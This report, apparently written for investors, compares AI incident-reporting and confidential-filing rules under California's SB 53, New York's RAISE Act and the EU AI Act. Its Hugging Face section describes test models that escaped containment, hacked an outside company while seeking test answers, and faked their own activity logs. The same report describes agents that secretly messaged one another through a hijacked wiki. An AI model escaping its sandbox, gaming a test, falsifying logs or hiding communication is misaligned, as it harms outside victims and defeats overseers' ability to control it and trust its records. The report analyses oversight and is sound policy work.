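Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. A thief could copy a company's best model and destroy much of its value, but the company would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt. Late amendments narrowed some of the categories to events that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

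The EU's term is "serious incident". Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, lists the harms in the AI Act's definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious damage to someone's health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

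The two definitions overlap only partly. If a model caused serious property damage well below $1 billion, its developer might have to report it only in Europe. California alone might require a report if a model deceived its developer but harmed nobody.

Neither definition covers near misses in general. Under the EU Code, signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess a framework or update a model report (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Signatories don't have to report each near miss.

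### Deadlines, recipients and publication

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Code sets deadlines in days, depending on the harm. The table combines the Code's deadlines with those for California, from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, and those for New York, from Morrison Foerster.

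| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
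| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees later | Anonymized yearly summary, first due 1 January 2027 | Anonymized yearly summary from 1 January 2028 | No routine publication |

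A New York incident report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports this thin would leave out how the company detected the problem, how long that took, and whether similar events had happened before. Investors would want these details too, because they help show whether the company was unlucky or careless.

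Members of the public can also report incidents to California, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but they cannot obtain the reports through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025). Officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

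### California's anonymized summary

California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027 and the second a year later, according to the state's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The summary will give totals without developers' names. A developer that discovered an incident on 5 January 2026 had until 20 January to report it, but investors relying on the summary would not see it counted until almost a year after that.

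An illustrative example shows how little they could do with the total. Imagine that the summary counts three incidents, that six companies were covered, and that each incident was equally likely to have happened at any of the six, independently of the others. The chance that a particular company had at least one is:

1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 42%

The answer is 42% for each of the six companies, so an investor cannot use it to rank them. An investor who already thought one company was riskier than the rest would still think so, but the total would provide no further evidence for that view.

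The total number of incidents could change an investor's view of the whole industry. If it rose from three to twelve the next year, the chance that any given company had at least one incident would rise from 42% to 89%. That might be a reason to pay less for shares in all six companies.

Naming the companies would give investors much more information. If all three incidents had happened at one company, an investor would have good reason to examine it closely, because that would happen only one time in 36 if all six companies had equal risk. Investors can recover part of this information by asking each company whether it filed a report. If one company confirms in writing that it had no incidents, the chance that any given one of the other five had at least one rises to 1 − (4/5)³, or about 49%.

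Arnold and Llerena see a benefit in anonymous totals, which let governments gather information without punishing a company for finding its own problems. A company that expects a named report to lower its share price may search less hard for incidents, or interpret the definition of an incident more narrowly. But because anonymous totals don't name companies, they can't help an investor choose between them. A state could reduce this conflict by publishing the names after a delay, though the information would then be older.

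### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, and it meant to keep the models inside a closed environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data. They were apparently looking for answers to the test, and no human had told them to attack anyone. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

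The dates up to 21 July, and the account of the test, come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned something new |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Some OpenAI staff |
| 10–13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the attack |
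| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own test | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | The public |
| Late July | The broadcaster KQED reported that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the case | The public |
| 31 July | European Commission officials confirmed that OpenAI had briefed them | The public |
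| 10 August | A California official told a hearing that the case fell below the reporting threshold | The public |
| 21 August | OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The public, including about the missed warnings |
| 7 September | The Commission confirmed a formal OpenAI report on a different incident | The public |
| 14 October | Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic | The public |

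An investor whose purchase of OpenAI shares closed on 17 July could have read about the attack without knowing that it was connected to OpenAI. By 1 August, a buyer would have known about OpenAI's role, but not that its staff had seen early signs in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported those signs on 26 August, when OpenAI released its technical report.

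OpenAI disclosed the incident in stages. It described its findings as preliminary in its first statement (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, it added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services during the incident and a few more during other tests.

The incident mattered to the business even though it caused no injuries. OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed some training. On 26 August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". An investor would probably consider that material, however the incident is classified under state law.

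METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own investigation on the same day, but its terms excluded much of what an investor would ask. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the two groups could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI to learn what its managers knew in May and June.

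### Whether California's law applied

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had no duty to report because the law covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

Arnold and Llerena reached a similar conclusion less firmly. Nobody had been hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and each of its conditions is open to argument:

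- **Deception of the developer.** When they wrote in July, it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood investigation later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, which makes deception easier to argue.
- **The exception for evaluations.** OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking skills on set tasks, not an attack on a real company. On that reading the exception doesn't apply, contrary to KQED's account.
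- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, because the incident was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI has since called it a "warning shot" and acknowledged that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. That helps the other side, but a warning about future models is not the same as proof that this incident met the legal test.

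The state took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, but the office did not change its position after they came out. It told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

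Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the summer that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. The state's summary due in January could therefore list zero critical safety incidents for a year in which models from three leading developers broke into outsiders' systems. Investors should not read a total of zero as good news about every company.

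A zero could also mean that companies were not reporting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Wider definitions alone would not have brought the news to investors any sooner. If every regime had covered the attack, and the time limits had run from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, the reports would have been due on these dates:

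- New York: 23 July
- EU Code, for a cybersecurity breach: 25 July
- California: 4 August

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of them. A duty to report near misses might have made a larger difference. If the signs that staff saw in late May had been reportable, a 15-day deadline would have passed by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack began. Officials could then have asked OpenAI about its containment while there was time to fix it. The report would have been confidential, so investors still would not have seen it.

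### The dispute over EU law

A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public (Foo, 2026, reporting for Reuters). In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI probably gave the Commission little advance notice. It did not trace the attack to its own models until 20 July and disclosed it the next day, so it could have told the Commission about its role at most a day or so before the public.

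That briefing was separate from the formal incident report that the Commission confirmed on 7 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the report concerned a dormant German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents occupied for two months in the spring and used to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. The Commission would not say when OpenAI sent the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was prompt.

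Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents of this kind may not have to be reported. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank cep, argues that it did not, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and the model mainly responsible was never for sale.

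That argument is strong for the research model but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not describe as a pre-release model. OpenAI says agents running on Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. If a regulator treats Sol's part as a separate incident, it may not matter that a more capable, unreleased model did most of the damage. The exclusion for testing could still protect OpenAI if it also covers tests of a model already on sale, so the outcome may depend on how the Commission reads it.

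Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the case would also have to count as serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests that its drafters thought some breaches serious enough to report, but the Code can't extend the Act beyond the Act's own text.

Hennis raises the same doubt about the wiki, where the harm was even harder to identify, and suggests two reasons OpenAI might have filed anyway: under the Code, reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and OpenAI had just promised to disclose more. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Even if investors could count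 OpenAI's formal reports, they therefore would not know how many incidents it had had.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, confirmed, without naming the companies, that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The replies will go to the AI Office, so investors may learn what is in them only if the Commission takes public action.

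### OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law that had not covered OpenAI's own incident. It wants developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would define these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

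The Hugging Face attack would fit that definition. The wiki case probably would not, since the agents took over a disused public site and stole nothing. A model's escape from its test environment would not fit either if it didn't put anyone else's secrets at risk, even though it would show the same weakness in containment.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports some less generous explanations for its change of mind. A large company can absorb the cost of stricter rules more easily than a smaller competitor can, and supporting them could help OpenAI reassure regulators and investors after the hack. These motives don't make the proposal bad, but they mean investors shouldn't treat OpenAI's support for regulation as evidence that its containment has improved.

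For investors, the main weakness of the quoted proposal is that it calls for monitoring but not publication. If California added the new incidents to its existing system, officials would learn more and the yearly total would rise, but the companies would stay anonymous. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, would require companies to publish the records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. This would be more useful to outsiders because investors could have experts examine the records, though companies would object that the records reveal research methods and could help attackers.

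California does not appear to have amended SB 53's incident rules since OpenAI made its proposal, which came only ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the company went on to support four other state bills, which Nair identifies as SB 813 on independent risk assessments, AB 1405 on AI auditors, SB 1119 on child safety and AB 1864 on biological threats. As Nair describes them, none would change what counts as a critical safety incident. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology may not lead to changes in the incident rules either, because its required recommendations concern which models and developers the law covers.

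New York may be able to act sooner, since its new office might be able to use its rule-making power to ask for reports of near misses or summaries that name companies.

### Which channel informed investors first

Hugging Face was the first to make the attack public, and OpenAI was the first to tell the public that its own models were responsible. Investors in Hugging Face, which is also a private company, could learn of the attack on 16 July. Investors in OpenAI could not learn of its involvement until 21 July, unless the company had told its larger shareholders privately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also announced the incident on social media, and news agencies had reported it widely by the next day (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The Commission may have known a little earlier, but it did not tell the public until OpenAI had, and California's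 reporting system provided no information.

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it had found the cause, but it had little chance of keeping it secret because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating. The wiki case is a better test of what happens when there is no victim to report the incident. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, months after it took place. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web.

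Like voluntary outside reviews, voluntary disclosure can mislead an investor who compares companies. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. The other companies may have contained their models better, or they may have had failures they did not notice or publish.

An investor who wants a fair comparison has to ask every company the same question. The investor would do better to ask about every case in the past year in which a model left its test environment or entered someone else's systems without permission, when staff first noticed, and when they told the board, than to ask whether the company has had a "critical safety incident". OpenAI could have answered no to the latter in August, on California's reading of the law.

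## Filings that only regulators see

Developers also send governments routine filings, whether or not anything has gone wrong. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so California's law did not require a public report on it. Any assessment of the risks the model posed inside the company belonged in a separate filing that goes only to the state.

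### Summaries of risk from internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own frontier models. Developers file these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. They submit them through a secure portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the law covers internal use because a model that only employees can reach may still be dangerous.

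These summaries could give an investor an early view of a company's next model. Suppose staff start using a new model on 1 March and the company releases it on 1 September. On a quarterly schedule, the state could have two summaries covering the model by the end of June, while the public would wait until September for the model report.

The act does not specify what a summary must contain. A developer that carried out no assessment in a quarter has nothing to summarise, although it may be breaking its own framework if it promised an assessment there. Two companies' summaries could therefore differ as much as their frameworks do, and an investor who obtained both might struggle to compare them.

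An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments. Legislators removed that requirement late in the process to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state's anonymised yearly reports will cover incidents and employees' complaints but not the summaries of these assessments that companies send to the state, so the public may not learn how many the state received.

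New York copied the duty, with two changes that give officials more control. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to get the new office's agreement for any schedule other than quarterly. It also lets the office put any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety into its yearly report, which could include an account of internal-use risk across the industry.

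### What the EU AI Office receives

Companies that sign the EU Code send the AI Office much fuller documents. They must hand over each Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if it has an interim report and thinks the company is acting in good faith. A company must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

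Besides the test results and the reasons for release, the Code's text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a Model Report to cover:

- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ
- which attackers its security is meant to keep out, and what protections it has in place
- the known limits of its safety measures
- how it uses the model to develop, oversee or test other models
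- technical findings that could change the risks, such as a much more efficient training method

An investor would probably learn more from this report than from any document the three regimes make public. The six-month plan is relevant to both revenue and risk, and successive updates would show whether the company's safeguards were keeping pace with its models. The AI Office can also request a detailed description of the model's architecture and records of the company's key risk decisions.

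The Code lets smaller companies give less detail. Meta has not signed the Code, so an investor comparing Google with Meta might find that only Google has written a report under it.

### New York's disclosure statement

From 2027, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contact people. A privately held developer must also list its 5% owners, including those of the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only owners of 50% or more.

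The statement gives the state information about the company's investors and contains nothing about safety. A venture fund that bought 6% of a laboratory would appear in the next statement, and if it sold its whole stake in 2028, the company would have to list it as a former owner until 2033. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, so a funding round that brings in a new 5% owner could well require a new filing.

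The state's public list of filers might include their owners. The law excludes contact details from the list, which would hardly be necessary if the list contained only company names. This suggests that legislators expected the office to publish more of the statement. If it publishes the owners, investors could see whether a rival or a major supplier holds a large stake. That might help them judge who could press the company to change course, but not how dangerous its models are.

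### The secrecy rules bind the authorities

California exempts the internal-use summaries from its Public Records Act, the law that lets people request documents from state bodies. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". New York has an equivalent exemption and limits access to authorised staff. The exemption refers to the wrong section of the act, but a court would probably treat that as a drafting error.

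*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else "involved in the application" of the Act to protect information "obtained in carrying out their tasks". This duty covers trade secrets, source code, security interests and continuing investigations. *Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble, describes the duty in the same way.

None of these rules appears to stop a company from showing its own filing to an investor. The state laws address what officials do with the documents. Article 78 is worded more broadly and could be read to cover developers as parties "involved in the application" of the Act, but it applies to information obtained in carrying out tasks under the Act, and a company writes its own Model Report. In banking, by contrast, US federal regulators treat their examination reports as their own property and bar banks from showing them to outsiders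 without permission.

| Filing | When the company files | Secrecy rule for the authority | What an investor could learn from a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Exempt from public-records requests | Risks from unreleased models, in the company's chosen form |
| New York internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Exempt from public-records requests | The same |
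| New York disclosure statement | Every two years, and after material changes | No specific exemption | Large owners, but nothing on safety |
| EU framework, full text | Within five business days of confirming each version | Article 78 | Risk tiers, planned safeguards and forecasts |
| EU Model Report, full text | At release, with regular updates for top models | Article 78 | Test results, safeguards and six-month plans |

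A large investor can therefore ask for copies before signing. These have an advantage over answers prepared for the investor, because the company wrote them for an official and can't adjust them to suit the sale. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to published documents, so it should cover the confidential summaries too. The investor can't ask the state to confirm that a copy is genuine, but can have the company promise in the purchase agreement that the copy is genuine.

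The company may still refuse, perhaps because it has agreed to keep an outside evaluator's findings confidential or doesn't want details of its security to circulate among a dozen bidders. Small shareholders will rarely have the bargaining power to insist, but they could request public records that the exemptions don't cover. For example, California's exemption names reports of internal-use assessments but not the letters in which developers set their filing schedules. Those letters would at least show which companies file and how often, unless the state found another ground for withholding them.

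### What a regulator's silence is worth

Investors might not need to read the filings if officials acted on bad news in them, because a company that had filed for a year without a lawsuit, a recall or a public warning would probably be safe.

How much the silence shows depends on how often regulators act. Suppose that 20% of companies are unsafe, and that a regulator acts against 30% of those and no others. Out of 100 companies, 20 are unsafe and the regulator acts against six of them. That leaves 14 unsafe companies among the 94 that hear nothing, so the chance that a given one of these is unsafe is:

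(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 15%

The regulator's silence lowers the investor's estimate of the chance that a company is unsafe only from 20% to 15%. If unsafe companies have company B's risk from the earlier example and the rest have company A's, the expected yearly loss on a $100 million holding falls from $4.2 million to about $3.9 million. If the regulator acted against 90% of unsafe companies, its silence would lower the estimate to about 2% and would be useful evidence of safety.

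Investors also can't use the regulator's silence to distinguish among companies that have faced no enforcement action, since the estimate is 15% for each of them. An enforcement action would identify an unsafe company if the regulator never acts against safe ones, but existing shareholders would learn this at the same time as everyone else.

Regulators also take some actions that the public can't see. The Commission confirmed in the autumn that it had sent formal requests for information, but it did not name the companies. If half of the actions in the example stayed private, an investor would see action against only 15% of unsafe companies, and seeing none against a given company would lower the estimated chance that it is unsafe from 20% to about 17.5%.

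#### Whether officials could act

In California even 30% may be too high. A developer doesn't violate SB 53 by honestly reporting a high risk from internal use. The Attorney General can sue over missing documents, false statements and broken framework commitments, but the act doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services make a company stop using a model. The act expressly allows the office to share incident reports and employees' reports with other parts of government, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. New York's act allows its office to share those summaries and directs it to consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.

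Investors should be able to infer more from the Commission's silence, because since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to models and order recalls. Article 78 also leaves authorities free to issue warnings. But the AI Office may not have enough staff to find the bad news in these reports. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter backed a call to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that existing staff were constantly working to urgent deadlines.

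Investors could also benefit without any enforcement if companies took more care because an official would read their filings. If that persuaded a quarter of the unsafe companies to become as safe as the others, the unsafe share would fall from 20% to 15%. The silence example also ended at 15%, but there only the investor's estimate of the danger fell, while here the danger itself falls. Bui's work on oil refineries gives some support for this, but the lower emissions were in states with numerical targets. SB 53 sets no such targets, so the effect may well be weaker. Greater care would help investors who own shares across the industry more than those choosing one company.

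### Why the files are closed

California's constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access to official records. In SB 53, they said that publishing the filings could endanger the public or make it harder to respond to an incident. A list of the attacks that a company's security can't withstand would help a thief, and an account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone reproduce the failure.

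Trade secrets are a separate concern, and a strong one for some of the European material. A rival could gain months from a company's six-month development plan or a description of a cheaper training method. That would hurt existing shareholders, who have paid for the research. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the Act as sending sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality, and connects this approach to the EU principles of transparency and proportionality.

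Companies may also be franker in private. For example, the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report was more open than the public one about how much AI had sped up the company's research. If California published every internal-use summary in full, companies would probably write less frankly, and officials would lose information that investors still wouldn't get.

### The case for releasing more

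These reasons justify withholding particular passages better than withholding whole documents. Both state legislatures let companies redact sensitive passages from a published framework, but they exempted the entire internal-use summary from public-records requests, even though a detail such as the date of an assessment would be of little use to a thief or a competitor.

A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 on different grounds. It argues that a company can often block access just by asserting a trade secret, with little evidence, while regulators must meet an undefined test of strict necessity. Article 78 applies that test to what authorities may request, so its first effect is on what information they receive. Signatories to the Code have largely given up this protection by promising unredacted reports, but the objection still applies to companies that haven't signed.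 The problem also affects any later release, because an official who can't tell a real trade secret from a merely asserted one will tend to withhold both.

Writing about the draft AI Act in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, Spina Alì and Yu proposed borrowing some of the pharmaceutical sector's ways of balancing disclosure and confidentiality. Drug companies submit detailed trial data to regulators, and the EU's medicines agency publishes many of the clinical reports after removing commercially confidential information. An AI regulator would find this harder to copy because each AI developer chooses many of its own tests, whereas drug trials follow fairly standard designs. The published reports would therefore be difficult to compare.

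A smaller release might serve investors better. For each named developer, a regulator could publish:

- the date of its latest internal-use assessment
- whether the assessment covered its most capable model
- whether someone independent checked the assessment
- whether the company changed its safeguards as a result

Only officials would see the frank text. Investors would get named companies, regular dates and a common format, the features that made the Toxics Release Inventory usable. The published facts would mostly describe companies' processes, so they would not show whose models were safer. But an investor could see that one developer had assessed its best model last month and another had not done so for a year. Publishing each company's risk rating would be less wise, at least without a common scale, because a company that expected investors to compare ratings would have a reason to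 rate its own risk low.

### What officials have proposed

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53 focuses on what governments should know. In the summary, Ziosi and the other writers call for California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents and to build the state's capacity to evaluate AI systems. They also ask how detailed published frameworks should be, which could lead to more public information. The summary does not propose making the confidential filings public. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the report may influence how that office handles the filings.

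In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the topics on which the agencies had to make recommendations: compulsory independent checks, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. California released its next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Embedded auditors could make the confidential summaries more reliable, but investors would benefit only if the auditors' findings became public or the company shared them.

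New York has the clearest power to go further without a new statute. Its office may consider additional "reporting or publication requirements". The act's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office, but the list is not exhaustive, so the office could probably ask for the four facts above.

The office would have to write such a rule carefully, because the act tells it to protect internal-use reports and exempts them from public-records requests. It could require each developer to publish a short statement when it files the confidential summary, so that the office releases nothing from its own files. A developer might still challenge the rule as a way around the confidentiality that the legislature granted. The disclosure statement should be easier to make public, since New York's exemption doesn't mention it, although the office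 might cite general protections for commercial or personal information if someone requested the owners' names.

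## Penalties for false or missing disclosures

An investor who reads a published or confidential report still has to decide whether to believe it. A penalty for lying can make the report more credible if the company would lose more by lying than it would gain.

### Why a penalty can make a statement believable

If there is no penalty for falsely claiming that AI models are safe, a riskier company can make the claim as easily as a safer one, and investors learn nothing from it. A penalty makes the claim informative because only a company that lies has to expect to pay.

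Suppose companies A and B from the earlier example must each report whether their latest model passed an important safety test. A's model passed and B's failed. If B always lies, both report a pass and the investor has to choose at random. If the threat of a penalty makes B lie only a quarter of the time, the investor can identify the safer company the other three-quarters of the time. The probability *q* of choosing A then rises from 50% to 87.5% (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5), and the expected loss of 9 − 6*q* falls from $6 million to $3.75 million.

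A company that cares only about money will lie if

gain from the lie > probability of getting caught × cost of getting caught

If a company sells $10 billion of new shares and hiding a bad test result raises the price by 1%, the company gains $100 million. If it has an even chance of getting caught, getting caught would have to cost it more than $200 million to make the lie unprofitable on average.

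A company can be penalised for a false statement only if the statement is precise enough to be false. Penalties for lying therefore give companies a reason to be vague, as binding frameworks do. Legislators can limit this only by also penalising companies that leave out required information.

### What each regime punishes

SB 53 bans developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk, as quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Large frontier developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework.

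That section covers only large frontier developers, so a laboratory with $400 million in revenue would not face this fine for lying about catastrophic risk, even though such lies are prohibited.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Banned if material and about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, framework compliance | Same approach as California | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information |
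| Good-faith exception | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Same approach as California | None as such, but the Commission must show intent or negligence |
| Who may act | Attorney General only | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

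California's exception protects a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed the results of a careless test might therefore still be liable. An exception like this is sensible, because evaluators disagree about how to interpret safety tests and companies would otherwise publish as few judgements as possible. But it also makes it hard to penalise a company for wrongly concluding that "the risk is low". A false factual statement, such as one about how many tests the company ran, is much harder to defend as reasonable.

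Legislators added the exception during drafting and also cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

The chance that a developer is caught may depend most on employees, because an employee who ran a test would know if the published result was wrong and an outside reader usually would not. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the Attorney General and requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, these developers must also give the employee who reported a concern monthly updates and brief officers and directors every quarter.

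### The fine in proportion

Anthropic's 2026 funding round valued the company at $965 billion. A single fine at California's $1 million maximum would be about 0.0001% of that, and an investor with $100 million of Anthropic shares would in effect bear about $104 of it. The $10 million maximum in the earlier draft would still have been only about 0.001% of the company's value.

The EU fine is large enough to matter. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the 3% maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. If that developer were worth $965 billion, the investor's share of the fine would be about $155,000. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so most would probably fall well below the maximum.

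The EU fine, though, is for misleading the Commission, and much of what companies tell the Commission stays confidential. The fine may therefore add more credibility to a confidential Model Report than to a public system card, which is another reason for a large investor to ask for a copy of the report.

#### Reputation

A company caught lying may lose customers, staff and investors. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examines 585 companies that US regulators had pursued for misrepresenting their finances. It estimates that the companies lost more than seven times as much from damage to their reputations as from all the legal penalties combined.

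False safety disclosures may damage a company's reputation less than false accounts do. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as the legal penalties would explain, so reputational damage added little. This is probably because false accounts hurt the people who deal with a company, while pollution mostly hurts others. An AI catastrophe would also mostly hurt people who had no dealings with the developer. But customers who give a developer their data have reason to care about its security, so it would probably lose more business for lying about security than for lying about biological weapons.

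#### Court orders

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can cost a company more than any of these fines. If a new model would earn $1 billion a month, an order that delayed it by six weeks would cost about $1.5 billion in sales. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, but a state can seek an injunction under older laws, as California did in November 2026.

### The Midas Project's allegations

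By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53's duties began, California had not announced a fine under the act. The most detailed public accusation came in September, when the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI's legal framework commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The assessment includes assigning the model to the framework's risk tiers. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them.

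OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, and it described the legal framework as explaining how its practices match regulatory requirements.

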